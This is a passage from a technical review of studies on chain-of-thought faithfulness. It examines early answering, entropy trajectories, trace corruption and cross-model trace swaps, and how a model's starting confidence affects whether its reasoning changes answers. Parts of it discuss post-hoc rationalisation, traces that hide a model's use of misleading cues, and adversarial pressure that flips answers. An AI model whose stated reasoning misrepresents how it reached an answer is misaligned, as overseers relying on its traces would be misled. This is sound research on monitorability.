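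The 24% for reasoning-trained models is an average over tasks with very different results. On the LSAT's analytical reasoning questions, Qwen3-32B went from 32% correct without reasoning to 89% with it, and QwQ-32B went from 40% to 93%. Reasoning must therefore have changed at least 57% of Qwen3-32B's answers and at least 53% of QwQ-32B's. On commonsense questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy went from 85% to 84%.

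An appendix reports how uncertain the models were before they began to reason, measured by normalised entropy:

| Questions | Distilled | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Law school admission (LSAT) | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Story-based puzzles (MuSR) | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
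| Yes/no questions with hidden steps (StrategyQA) | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.72 |

The distilled models started with more uncertainty than the instruction-tuned ones on every group of questions, and their answers changed more than twice as often. GPQA also fits the prediction, because it was both the task where the instruction-tuned models were most uncertain and the task where their trajectories moved. These comparisons are between kinds of model and between tasks, so differences in training and difficulty could explain both patterns.

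StrategyQA fits less well. The reasoning-trained models were more uncertain there than on any other group, and more uncertain than the distilled models. Yet the researchers name only GPQA as an exception to Qwen3-32B's mostly flat trajectories. The entropy of 0.72 is an average over two models, and QwQ-32B may have contributed more of it. But even if QwQ-32B's entropy were the maximum of 1, Qwen3-32B's would be about 0.44 if the two count equally, well above that of the instruction-tuned models.

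The distilled models' first answers may also be unreliable. Without reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 86% of the LSAT's reading comprehension questions right, but only 19% of the commonsense questions, which is no better than guessing among their five options. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size from a related family, got 87% of the commonsense questions right without reasoning. It seems unlikely that the distilled model had almost no everyday knowledge and then reached 86% on these questions by reasoning. More probably, forcing an answer failed to draw out the knowledge it had, as with the forced openings described earlier in the study of thinking inertia.

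If so, part of the 65% comes from measuring the starting point badly. With five options, a first answer unrelated to the question will differ from the final one about 80% of the time, whatever the reasoning does. The distilled models' average entropy of 0.59 on the same questions corresponds to about 2.6 equally likely options out of five, so they did favour some options. But all three scored 19 or 20%, which is about chance, so which options they favoured had little to do with which was correct. A preference for certain letters would produce this pattern.

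The researchers take the jump at the last step as a sign that the model needed the whole trace to reach its answer, but the jump may occur only because the closing line states the conclusion.

A more direct test is to sort individual questions by how strong the model's first answer was. Wan and colleagues did this and found that the answers with and without reasoning agreed mostly on questions where the model started with a strong belief.

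### Entropy along the trace

*Think or Not?* (2025) split traces by QwQ-32B into paragraphs and, after each one, measured the entropy over the possible answers instead of the probability of one option. A paragraph's information gain is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

Before any reasoning, the model was more certain on questions it later answered correctly, and it gave the correct answer a higher probability. The paper calls this an initial intuition, and it was strongest on commonsense questions and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Entropy then dropped rapidly in the first part of the trace on commonsense questions, but on ProntoQA, a set of logic questions with two possible answers, entropy rose before it fell.

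These curves group questions by whether the final answer was right. Studying near ties would require grouping them by their starting entropy, because a question the model answers correctly may have started near a tie or with one answer clearly favored.

Information gain would also be a misleading measure for such a comparison. The paragraphs' gains add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, so a trace can't remove more uncertainty than the model started with. In natural-log units, the entropy is 0.69 for a model at 55% yes and 0.20 for a model at 95% yes, so the trace can gain more than three times as much in the first case, however the model uses its reasoning. If a trace takes the model from 95% yes to 95% no, the total gain is zero, even though the reasoning has reversed the answer.

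*Think or Not?* applied its findings by stopping the reasoning once entropy fell below a threshold. On six benchmarks, this halved the number of tokens QwQ-32B generated and raised average accuracy by about 1%. The reasoning that was cut off therefore did not improve overall accuracy. It may still have changed individual answers, since corrections and new errors can cancel out in the average.

In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models 100 problems in coding, mathematics, science and logic, and asked for an answer after every step. Entropy tended to stay high for a while, drop abruptly and then stay low. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the model they describe in most detail, accuracy was below 20% before the drop and above 60% after it.

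The researchers lined up all the traces at their steepest drop before averaging them, which makes the average curve look sharper than it otherwise would. Even curves that wander at random would show a step in the middle if averaged this way. The researchers also plot individual traces, which are better evidence that the drop is real.

The timing of the drop depended on difficulty:

| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems |
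|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.9% of the way through | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.0% | 52.0% |

Again, this compares easy problems with hard ones, and the model probably didn't start near a tie on many of them. When a model has to give a number without any options to choose from, its probability may start out spread over many numbers, which gives high entropy without a near tie between two answers. The measure also differs from an entropy over options because it averages the uncertainty over every token of the answer. If the model can complete a long number once it has the first digit, the later digits lower the average.

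Xu's group also tested stopping the reasoning once a detector found the drop in entropy. This used about a tenth fewer tokens, and average accuracy over three difficult benchmarks fell from 64.3% to 63.1%. The loss was larger for Qwen3-14B on competition mathematics, where accuracy fell from 81.5% to 77.7% on one year's problems and from 71.7% to 69.0% on another's. Some of that loss may come from stopping before the real drop. But the reasoning that was cut off was still improving some answers, so low entropy at one point in a trace doesn't guarantee that the rest is post hoc.

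### Letting the reasoning finish from each point

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues let models finish their reasoning instead of forcing an answer. Sixteen open models each wrote one trace per question on four sets of mathematics and science questions. Every sixteen tokens along a trace, the researchers sampled sixteen continuations and let each reach its own answer. They call the shares of continuations ending in each answer, tracked across these checkpoints, an answer-distribution trajectory. In their example, 12 is the most common answer at first, but 18 later becomes more common.

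At the very start of the trace, this method measures how final answers split across complete traces, rather than the model's answer before reasoning, which early answering measures. It therefore can't find questions on which the model is near a tie before it reasons.

The researchers divide correct traces into those in which the correct answer led throughout and those in which it started behind and ended ahead, which they call rescues. They divide wrong traces into those in which the correct answer never led and those in which it led at first but lost the lead. Models with similar accuracy had quite different proportions of these four types. Unlike counts of changed answers, the categories show the direction of a change, but they don't show how narrow the initial lead was.

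They also measured how many answers were still in contention over the course of each trace, and split the variation into differences between models, between tasks and between individual traces. About two-thirds of it was between traces by the same model on the same task. Since there was one trace per question, this includes differences between questions, such as how close to a tie the model was at the start of each. Comparing one task's average with another's, as Lanham's group did, leaves out all of this variation.

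However, sixteen samples are too few to tell reliably which of two nearly tied answers is more likely. If the true split is 55–45, the less likely answer will lead by chance in about a quarter of sets of sixteen, and the two will tie in nearly a fifth. The leading answer would then appear to change between checkpoints even if the reasoning had no effect. This noise is greatest near a tie, so sorting these data by closeness would show more apparent changes among the near ties whether or not the reasoning mattered more there.

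When continuations are resampled from successive points in a trace, the average probability of any particular answer stays level, and average entropy can only fall or stay the same. Suppose that 60% of the continuations from some point end in yes. After the next sentence, the share might be 80% or 40%, but the average over all possible next sentences has to be 60%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, normalised entropy falls from 0.97 to an average of 0.85. Entropy would fall even if the model wrote "I'll pick one at random" and then named an answer. A fall in entropy under resampling therefore shows that the model is settling on an answer, but not that it has good reasons to. The rule doesn't apply to forced answers, which is how entropy could rise at first on ProntoQA.

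### What a flat curve leaves open

A flat confidence trajectory doesn't prove that the reasoning did nothing. One reason is that, as in the river example, the same push changes a probability less near certainty than near a tie, so settled questions tend to have flatter curves. Plotting the log-odds would remove this effect.

Tracking the probability of the final answer exaggerates the contrast between near ties and settled questions. If 55% of traces end in yes and 45% in no, and the model's first answer has the same split, the average curve starts at about 50% (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45). With a 95–5 split, it starts at about 90%. If every trace ends with the model nearly certain, both curves finish close to 100%, so the curve rises by about 50 points for the near tie and about 10 for the settled question. This would happen even if the model picked its answers at random and the trace only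 stated them.

Averages can also hide movement in individual traces. If a doubt lowers the probability early in some traces and late in others, and a later step restores it each time, the average curve may show only a slight dip. Plotting each trace separately would reveal the movement if the researcher asks for an answer often enough. When an objection and its answer fall within a single step, the trace will look flat at any cut between steps.

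A trace with a flat curve can also still be faithful. In the experiments with misleading cues in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, reasoning-trained models had flat curves even in traces that acknowledged using the cue.

The most important limitation of early answering is that it uses only parts of the trace the model wrote, so it can't show what the model would have answered after different reasoning. If a confident model writes traces that support its first answer, as the biased-writing explanation suggests, the probability of that answer will stay high from the first sentence to the last. The curve will look the same if the model ignores the trace completely. To distinguish these two cases, researchers would need to give the model a trace that argues for the other answer.

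## Corrupting, removing or replacing the reasoning

Replacing a model's reasoning with a trace that supports the other answer is a different test from removing the reasoning. On the question about the Danube and the Thames, the model starts at 95% yes, and its own reasoning would nearly always support yes. Deleting that reasoning leaves the answer the same because the model didn't need it. But if an inserted trace with a wrong river length lowered the log-odds by 4, they would fall from 2.94 to −1.06, or about 26% yes, and the model would answer no.

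Removing the chain of thought tests whether the model needs it to reach its answer, while corrupting it tests whether the model follows incorrect reasoning.

### Inserting a mistake

Lanham and colleagues corrupted traces as well as truncating them. They had a second language model rewrite one sentence of a trace to contain a mistake, then deleted everything after that sentence. The original model wrote the rest of the trace and answered. In the television example, the altered sentence gives the share of owners with at least four sets as 20% instead of 24%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The researchers describe this as picking the closest option, though the correct answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer to 6%.

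As with early answering, the score is how often the answer changed, averaged over the mistake's position in the trace. It was 0.52 on AQuA, 0.31 on LogiQA, 0.07 on ARC Easy, and between 0.11 and 0.23 on the other five tasks.

High accuracy limits how high truncation scores can go, but it doesn't limit these scores in the same way, because a mistake in the reasoning can lead the model to a wrong answer it would not otherwise have given. The score of 0.07 is therefore better evidence that the trace has little influence on that task. Across the eight tasks, the scores still fall as accuracy without reasoning rises (a rank correlation of −0.90). But this compares easy tasks with hard ones, not near ties with settled answers, and mistakes may be easier to spot on easy tasks.

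The model writes the rest of the trace itself, so it can correct the error. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have corrected the error in its next sentence. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) predicts that models recover more often when the text contains more evidence against the error. They should recover most often when a number differs from one given earlier, less often from a wrong calculation, and least often when later steps repeat the error. The 20% in the television example should be the easiest kind of error to recover from, since the question gives the figure as 24%.

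Regeneration also makes it hard to tell why a confident model returns to its first answer. The model may give the mistaken sentence little weight (the discounting explanation), or it may write new sentences that lead back to the answer it already favoured (the biased-writing explanation). The score also includes answers that would have changed if the model had rewritten the ending without any mistake, which is especially likely near a tie.

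A changed answer also doesn't always mean that the model followed the error. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered reasoning models' own traces in seven ways, sampled continuations, and found that a change of style could also make models less likely to recover.

### Removing the trace and arguing against it

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran both a removal test and a corruption test on two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four tasks with two options each. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits a described order of objects, whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a statement about sports is plausible. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct answers that the model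 had given with reasoning.

They removed the trace by replacing it with an ellipsis followed by the opening words of the answer. To make the trace argue against the answer, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the model's own trace, such as adding a negation or swapping a word, until it implied the wrong option. They told GPT-5 not to state that option, so the model could not copy it.

| Task | Answers changed by the ellipsis | Answers changed by the contrary trace | Average accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
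|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% | 1.2 |
| Logical Deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% | 9.7 |
| Social Chemistry | 0–2% | 10–38% | −0.2 |
| Sports Understanding | 10–52% | 16–54% | 9.4 |

The ranges cover the five models. The ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were on Sports Understanding, where it changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's.

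On Anachronisms, the contrary trace changed more than half of the answers for every model. Yet deleting the reasoning rarely changed an answer, and having it raised accuracy by only about a point on average, although Qwen 2.5 7B gained 12 points. So reasoning can be post hoc, with the answer fixed before the model writes its own trace, even when a contrary trace from outside can change that answer. The paper describes such answers as "held defeasibly".

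On Anachronisms, the models' own traces seldom changed the answer, but contrary traces often did. This fits the biased-writing explanation well and fits badly with the idea that these models largely ignore contrary traces. However, the researchers did not sort the questions by how strongly the models favored their first answer, so the results don't show whether answers changed more often when the models started near a tie.

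Averaged over the models, the contrary trace changed only 18% of answers on Social Chemistry, compared with 68% on Anachronisms, even though probes could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began on both tasks. The models may have discounted contrary reasoning more on social questions, or the contrary traces may have been weaker. One Social Chemistry question asks whether keeping things clean is appropriate, and it is hard to argue convincingly that it isn't, whereas a single false date may be enough to make an anachronism seem acceptable.

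The ellipsis results probably understate how much the models needed their reasoning. On Logical Deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B got 83.2% right with reasoning and 72.4% without it, so at least 13% of its correct answers must have depended on the reasoning. The ellipsis changed none of the 50 correct answers tested. If it changed 13% of correct answers overall, a sample of 50 would show no changes only about once in a thousand times. The researchers think the ellipsis prompt made the task easier because it kept the reasoning in its worked examples, unlike the answer-only prompt used for the 72.4% result.

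If the ellipsis changes more answers where the model starts closer to a tie, contrary traces should also change more answers in the same combinations of model and task. The two rates of change are only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.36 across the 20 combinations. On Sports Understanding, Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed its answer twice as often when the trace was missing (32%) as when the trace argued for the wrong option (16%), though with 50 answers in each test this could be chance.

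### Tasks that a model cannot do without the trace

Removing the reasoning has a much larger effect on competition mathematics. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) erased the chain-of-thought of open reasoning models on the MATH-500 and AIME problem sets, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

They explain this by noting that a model passes text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence. Writing a token and reading it back allows more steps. Some tasks need more sequential steps as the question gets longer, such as working out the combined result of a list of rearrangements of five objects. On a version of this task with 60 possible results, small transformers trained to write out each step solved every length the researchers tested. When the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy fell to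 chance.

He et al. prove that no training method could avoid such a loss, and that filler text would not help either. Lanham et al. had earlier replaced the trace with strings of dots, some as long as the longest trace for the question, and also found no gain in accuracy.

The model needs a trace on these tasks because of how much computation they require, so a large effect from removing the trace is not evidence that the model started near a tie.

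### Reading the answer off the trace

He and colleagues also found that shuffling the sentences of a trace did not lower accuracy on the mathematics problems. When they kept only the beginning of a trace, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. When giving their final answer, the models may therefore have been reading one already stated in the trace, regardless of how much work went into producing it.

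In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each solution ends with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%. With the answer line removed, the same kind of corruption lowered it only from 96% to 92%. When Garcia varied the working and the answer line separately, the model was right 95% of the time with wrong working and a correct answer line, but only 40% of the time with correct working and a wrong answer line.

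Most of that apparent sensitivity to reasoning came from one sentence. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* avoids this problem by using edited traces that don't state the answer.

The effect of a wrong final line varied greatly between models:

| Model | Followed the wrong final line | Accuracy with the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 5% |
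| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 30% |

The largest model got only 30% of answers right from the question alone, but 94% when it was given correct working followed by a wrong answer, so it must have used the working. Resisting one corrupted sentence therefore doesn't show that a model ignores its reasoning, since it can do so by relying on the rest of the trace.

Garcia also gives results for the 76 problems that Qwen 2.5-7B solved both with and without the answer line. Corrupting the final third changed 74 of those answers when the line was there and 8 when it wasn't. So a stated answer easily overturned the model's answer even on problems it solved reliably. However, the selection is based on how the model did when it had a worked solution, not on its first answer.

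These tests are sensitive to incidental wording. In one version, Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the calculation, and the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to 6%, mainly because the model put a minus sign in front of its answers.

An older experiment shows that a model may resist a bad trace even when its answer is easy to change by other means. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the numbers in GPT-3.5's traces with random ones. In other tests, they supplied fully correct traces or added a line to the question that suggested a wrong answer.

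| Condition | Accuracy on long additions | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Trace with random numbers | 76.4% | 1.8% |
| Correct trace supplied | 76.8% | 100% |
| Wrong answer suggested in the question | 22.8% | 74.6% |

Neither bad nor good reasoning had much effect on the model's answers to the additions, but a suggested answer changed most of them, so the small effect of reasoning does not show that those answers were fixed. On the word problems, the model followed the reasoning and ignored the suggestion. How easily an answer changes evidently depends on the type of influence as well as on how sure the model is. Bao's group compared tasks and did not measure how close the model started to a tie on each question.

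### Measuring the loss of confidence instead of flips

Counts of changed answers favour near ties, but some researchers instead measure how much confidence the model loses. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) propose one such measure, Normalized Logit Difference Decay, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it and compare the model's confidence with its confidence given the complete, correct trace.

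A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the log-odds between them. Let L be the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival on this scale. The measure is

NLDD = 100 × (L after the clean trace − L after the corrupted trace) / |L after the clean trace|

To compare models, Ye and colleagues first divide every lead by a constant that reflects how widely the model's logits vary. But the constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

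NLDD divides the loss by the lead after the clean trace, so the starting gap can again explain a difference in scores. Suppose a clean trace adds 1.5 to the log-odds on both river questions and a corrupted one subtracts 1.5. The Ural question ends at 1.70 or −1.30, and the Thames question at 4.44 or 1.44. Corruption lowers the log-odds by 3.0 in both cases, so the model uses the two traces in the same way, yet NLDD is 176% for the Ural and 68% for the Thames. NLDD gives the loss as a share of the distance to a tie, so a score above 100% means that the corruption has put another answer ahead. The undivided loss would not depend on the starting gap in this way.

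The division also makes the measure unstable when the clean trace leaves the model close to a tie. If the lead is 0.05, a loss of 1.5 gives a score of 3,000%. The researchers exclude only leads smaller than a millionth. The denominator also comes from the end of the trace, so it doesn't measure how close the first answer was to a tie.

Ye's group tested three models on 100 examples from each of three tasks and kept only the examples with correct final answers. On the logic questions in ProntoQA, the scores were 84% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 21% for Llama-3.1-8B and −52% for Gemma-2-9B. All three models were at least 99% accurate on these questions, so differences in accuracy don't explain the gaps. But DeepSeek and Llama could have lost the same amount if Llama's lead after the clean trace was four times DeepSeek's.

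A negative score means Gemma favoured the correct answer more strongly after the corrupted trace than after the original. The researchers call this post hoc rationalisation. But a trace that lowers the model's confidence is still affecting the answer, and because the corrupted version was also shorter, the missing later steps may have caused the difference. On GSM8K the scores were 96%, 97% and 61%. Deleting the final calculation must account for some of that loss, since it would lower confidence even without a mistake.

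In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measure how much the log-probability of the original answer drops when an irrelevant fact replaces one reasoning step. They either let the model write a new continuation, which lets it repair the reasoning, or keep the original later steps. With a new continuation, the average drop for their three baseline models was 0.58 to 1.16 on GSM8K and only 0.03 to 0.09 on the yes/no questions in StrategyQA.

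This measure can show an effect even when the answer doesn't flip, but it still depends on where the model starts. Lowering the log-odds of yes by 1.5 lowers its log-probability by 0.94 if the model starts at 55%, and by 0.16 if it starts at 95%. The measure also depends on the number of possible answers. If a model goes from certainty to guessing, the log-probability of its answer falls by 0.69 on a yes/no question and by 4.6 with a hundred equally likely numbers. So part of the difference between the tasks comes from their answer formats.

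On StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B got 87% right with reasoning and 40% without it, so removing the reasoning must have changed at least 47% of its answers. Yet cutting the trace at different points lowered the answer's log-probability by only 0.15 on average, which leaves about 86% of its probability. Accuracy of 40% is worse than guessing on yes/no questions, so the prompt for a direct answer probably failed to draw out what the model could already answer.

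### What happens when results are sorted by confidence

Most corruption studies compare tasks or models. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of disturbance into mathematical reasoning and tested 13 models. Arithmetic errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60% and larger models' accuracy by much less. Superfluous steps reduced accuracy by at most 6%, even in the smallest models. Larger models may start with firmer answers, but they are also better at detecting arithmetic errors, so model size is a poor proxy for how close to a tie a model starts.

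*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) divided individual correct answers into three groups by confidence and found that adversarial pressure over several turns of conversation flipped the least confident group most often. All three explanations predict this result, so it doesn't help choose between them. The pressure also came from the conversation rather than a corrupted trace, and the confidence was in an answer the model had already given rather than in a first answer before reasoning. Most of the confidence scores were between 93% and 95%, whether the answer was right or wrong. If those were probabilities on a two-option question, the difference would be only 0.36 in log-odds, so either a small difference in the margin had a large effect or something else made those answers easier to flip.

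Near-certain responses can also differ in how often they change when a trace is inserted. In the hint experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, two Qwen models kept the usual element less than 15% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 kept it about 26% of the time with an extreme hint and 44% with a plausible one. The responses were open-ended, so they had no margin between two options.

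The experiment in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* could be extended to test near ties directly. For each of the 1,000 selected answers, the option probabilities after the ellipsis would give a margin, and the probabilities after the contrary trace would show how far the log-odds moved. However, GPT-5's edits may not have been equally convincing on every question.

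## Sorting questions by how sure the first answer was

To isolate the effect of the starting margin, a study can measure how sure the model is on each question before it reasons, then compare questions from the same task. This is a more direct test than comparing easy tasks with hard ones. Wan and colleagues come closest to it, using three open models (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B). They measure the normalised entropy of the first answer, treating low entropy as a strong belief and high entropy as a weak one.

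Their questions came from five datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), SocialIQA (social situations), PIQA (physical common sense), StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several facts) and AQuA (algebra). A sixth set repeated StrategyQA with the necessary facts supplied. For the main analysis, the researchers sampled ten traces per question, deleted the closing sentence that stated the answer, and measured the model's probability for each answer option. This kept the model from copying the answer from the closing sentence, but any conclusion stated earlier in the trace remained.

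The researchers studied how the model writes a trace separately from how it uses one. To find out which answer each trace supports, they had four larger models read the question and the trace and vote. If the trace supports the first answer, the model has written in favor of its early lean, and if the final answer matches the trace, the model has followed it. Because the voting models also saw the question, they may have voted for the answer they thought was right when the trace was vague.

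### Strong first answers mostly survived

The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When the model's entropy was low, its answer tended to stay right or stay wrong, and correctness changed more often when entropy was high. This comparison of sure and unsure answers within a single task agrees with the weak claim about near ties. But each question has five options, so tracking correctness misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

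Traces on low-entropy questions were shorter and more often stated a conclusion outright. A larger share of their text explained the answer they reached, and a smaller share explained why the alternatives were wrong. They also supported the first answer more often. Mistral-7B showed similar patterns on SocialIQA, as did OLMo2-7B on CommonsenseQA for most of these features.

This is what the biased-writing explanation predicts, but it would also happen if the model had already learned the answer. A model that has learned that the Danube is far longer than the Thames will be confident in that answer immediately and will also write a short trace that supports it. Questions on which the model starts out confidently wrong are better evidence. As first answers became more confidently wrong, accuracy after reasoning fell steadily, while the rate at which the final answer matched the trace fell much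 less. Most of the errors therefore arose while the model was writing the traces, which supported wrong answers. Even so, a single error in what the model learned could produce both the wrong first answer and the wrong trace without the first causing the second.

### Did a sure model give the trace less weight?

To study how the model uses a trace, Wan and colleagues measure how much the trace raises the log-probability of the answer it supports:

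informativeness = ln [P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q)]

Here A is the answer the trace supports. The researchers divided the questions into bands by entropy and, within each band, correlated informativeness with features of the trace. Three features correlated more strongly with informativeness as entropy rose: how much the trace explained its answer, whether it stated a conclusion, and whether its text gave the same answer without the question. The researchers infer that a confident model relies on its belief and is not influenced by how the reasoning is presented, which is a form of the discounting explanation.

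However, the maximum informativeness of a trace depends on the starting probability of the answer it supports. If that answer starts at 95%, its log-probability can rise by at most 0.05. From 55% it can rise by up to 0.60, and from 2% by up to 3.9. So when the model starts out confident, informativeness varies mostly with whether the trace supports the first answer or a different one, rather than with the quality of its argument. That could weaken the correlations with the other features even if the model gave every trace its full weight.

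The pattern was also less clear in OLMo2-7B on CommonsenseQA, where only two features showed it. One was how directly the trace rejected or explained away the alternatives, a feature that showed no clear pattern in Mistral-7B. These correlations are weak evidence for discounting.

### One model reading another's reasoning

The swap test is stronger evidence because the model reading the trace (the reader) didn't write it. Wan and colleagues gave Mistral-7B's traces to OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-7B's traces to Mistral-7B. They kept only the cases where the trace contradicted the reader's first answer and was sufficient, meaning that its text led to the same answer with or without the question. They then sorted these cases by the reader's entropy and counted how often the reader's final answer matched the trace's answer.

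| Dataset | Writer | Reader | Strong belief | Middle | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

In all four rows, the reader followed the trace most often when its belief was weak. This can't be because the reader wrote biased traces, since another model wrote them and every trace opposed the reader's first answer. That leaves the gap explanation, the discounting explanation or both.

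The percentages can't distinguish between those two explanations. Suppose each question is a choice between the reader's first answer and the trace's answer, and the reader gives its first answer a probability of 95% when it is sure and 55% when it is unsure. To change the answer, the trace's push must exceed 2.94 in log-odds when the reader is sure and 0.20 when it is unsure. If the pushes average 2.94 with a standard deviation of 3.6, and the reader gives every trace the same weight, it follows the trace 50% of the time when sure and 78% when unsure. If the pushes average 5.88 with a standard deviation of 7.5, and the reader halves them when it is sure, the percentages are the same. Both explanations therefore match the first row of the table. The shift in log-odds would distinguish them, but the table records only whether the answers matched.

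The traces may also have differed in how convincing they were. When the reader's first answer is surer, it is more often right, so a trace that contradicts it is more often wrong and may be less convincing. Requiring the trace to be sufficient doesn't remove this difference, since a bad argument can still point clearly to one answer. The test also didn't compare the traces with irrelevant text, so some of the matches near a tie may be due to chance.

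Still, the reader models changed a confident first answer in 38% to 51% of these cases. Mistral-7B mostly kept its confident answers after its own reasoning but changed about half of them after reading OLMo2-7B's opposing reasoning on CommonsenseQA. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found a similar contrast on its anachronism task, where opposing reasoning changed many answers that stayed the same when the model's own reasoning was deleted.

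### Unsure models also departed from their own traces more often

Wan and colleagues report the opposite result when the models used their own traces, with final answers failing to match the trace more often when belief was weak. They call this mismatch unfaithfulness, but here the term refers only to whether the answer follows from the trace.

In the river example, if the pushes are random and average zero, the final answer contradicts the trace whenever the push opposes the first answer but is too small to flip it. That would happen about 5% of the time on the Ural question and nearly half the time on the Thames question. The gap explanation alone therefore predicts more mismatches when the model is sure, but the researchers found the opposite. Their result makes sense if traces seldom oppose the first answer on questions where the model is sure. If the pushes on the Thames question averaged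 +4, for example, fewer than 1% of traces would point to no, so mismatches would be rare.

The traces on uncertain questions may also have been harder to follow, since their text, read without the question, less often gave the same answer. Mistral-7B's answers on CommonsenseQA matched the trace about 96% of the time when the trace stated a conclusion partway through and about 80% of the time when it didn't. Traces written when the model was already sure stated such a conclusion more often, which would make a sure model look better at following its reasoning. Some apparent mismatches on vague traces may also be mistakes by the voting models.

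An answer that starts near a tie can therefore change more often but match the trace less often. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes answers changing without matching the trace in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, under adversarial pressure. When the model's answer first flipped from right to wrong, the trace still supported the right answer in about half of cases on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, where the answer is the last step of a calculation, the share was 32%. The results aren't sorted by how sure the model was, so they don't show whether this happens more near ties.

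### Plausible and implausible ties

Two options can be tied because both look likely or because neither does. Suppose a model gives each of two answers an average probability of 0.3 per token on one question and 0.001 on another. After rescaling, both questions are exact ties with a normalised entropy of 1.

To tell them apart, Wan and colleagues add up the probabilities before rescaling and take the logarithm of the sum, called log-sum-exp. It is ln 0.6, or −0.5, in the first case and ln 0.002, or −6.2, in the second. A tie between plausible answers therefore has a higher value than a tie between implausible ones.

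The kind of tie could affect what reasoning can do. In a plausible tie, the model may already have considerations on both sides, and one more could decide the answer. In an implausible tie, it may have no useful information, so it would have to work out or invent an answer in the trace. This is only a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure the trace's effect separately for each kind of tie. The measure also depends on wording, since a correct answer phrased unusually can have a low probability.

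The researchers use this distinction to explain why OLMo2-7B gained little from reasoning on StrategyQA when the facts were supplied. Its log-sum-exp values were lower than the other models', and the researchers take this to mean that the options were equally likely on the questions where it was uncertain. By their own definition, low values should mean equally unlikely options, so the explanation doesn't follow from the data.

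### Difficulty as a confounder

Wan and colleagues also use strength of belief to explain why reasoning helps some models and tasks more than others. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models reasoned before answering.

| Dataset | Options | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | −2.1 | +3.7 | +14.3 |
| SocialIQA | 3 | +0.2 | +6.7 | +10.1 |
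| PIQA | 2 | −0.8 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| StrategyQA | 2 | +3.5 | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| StrategyQA with facts | 2 | +7.4 | +5.7 | +2.6 |
| AQuA | 5 | +12.6 | +18.9 | +28.4 |

Mistral-7B had the lowest entropy on nearly every dataset and gained the least on the first three. But it gained as much as OLMo2-7B on StrategyQA, and more than either other model when the facts were supplied. StrategyQA had only 229 questions here, so gaps of a few points could be chance. These figures also compare models and tasks that differ in much more than how close they start to a tie.

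Difficulty can also confound the comparison within a task. A hard question may both leave the model unsure of its first answer and require more steps to solve, as in the multiplication example. Reasoning would then change more answers on uncertain questions because those questions need more working out, even if the margin itself had no effect.

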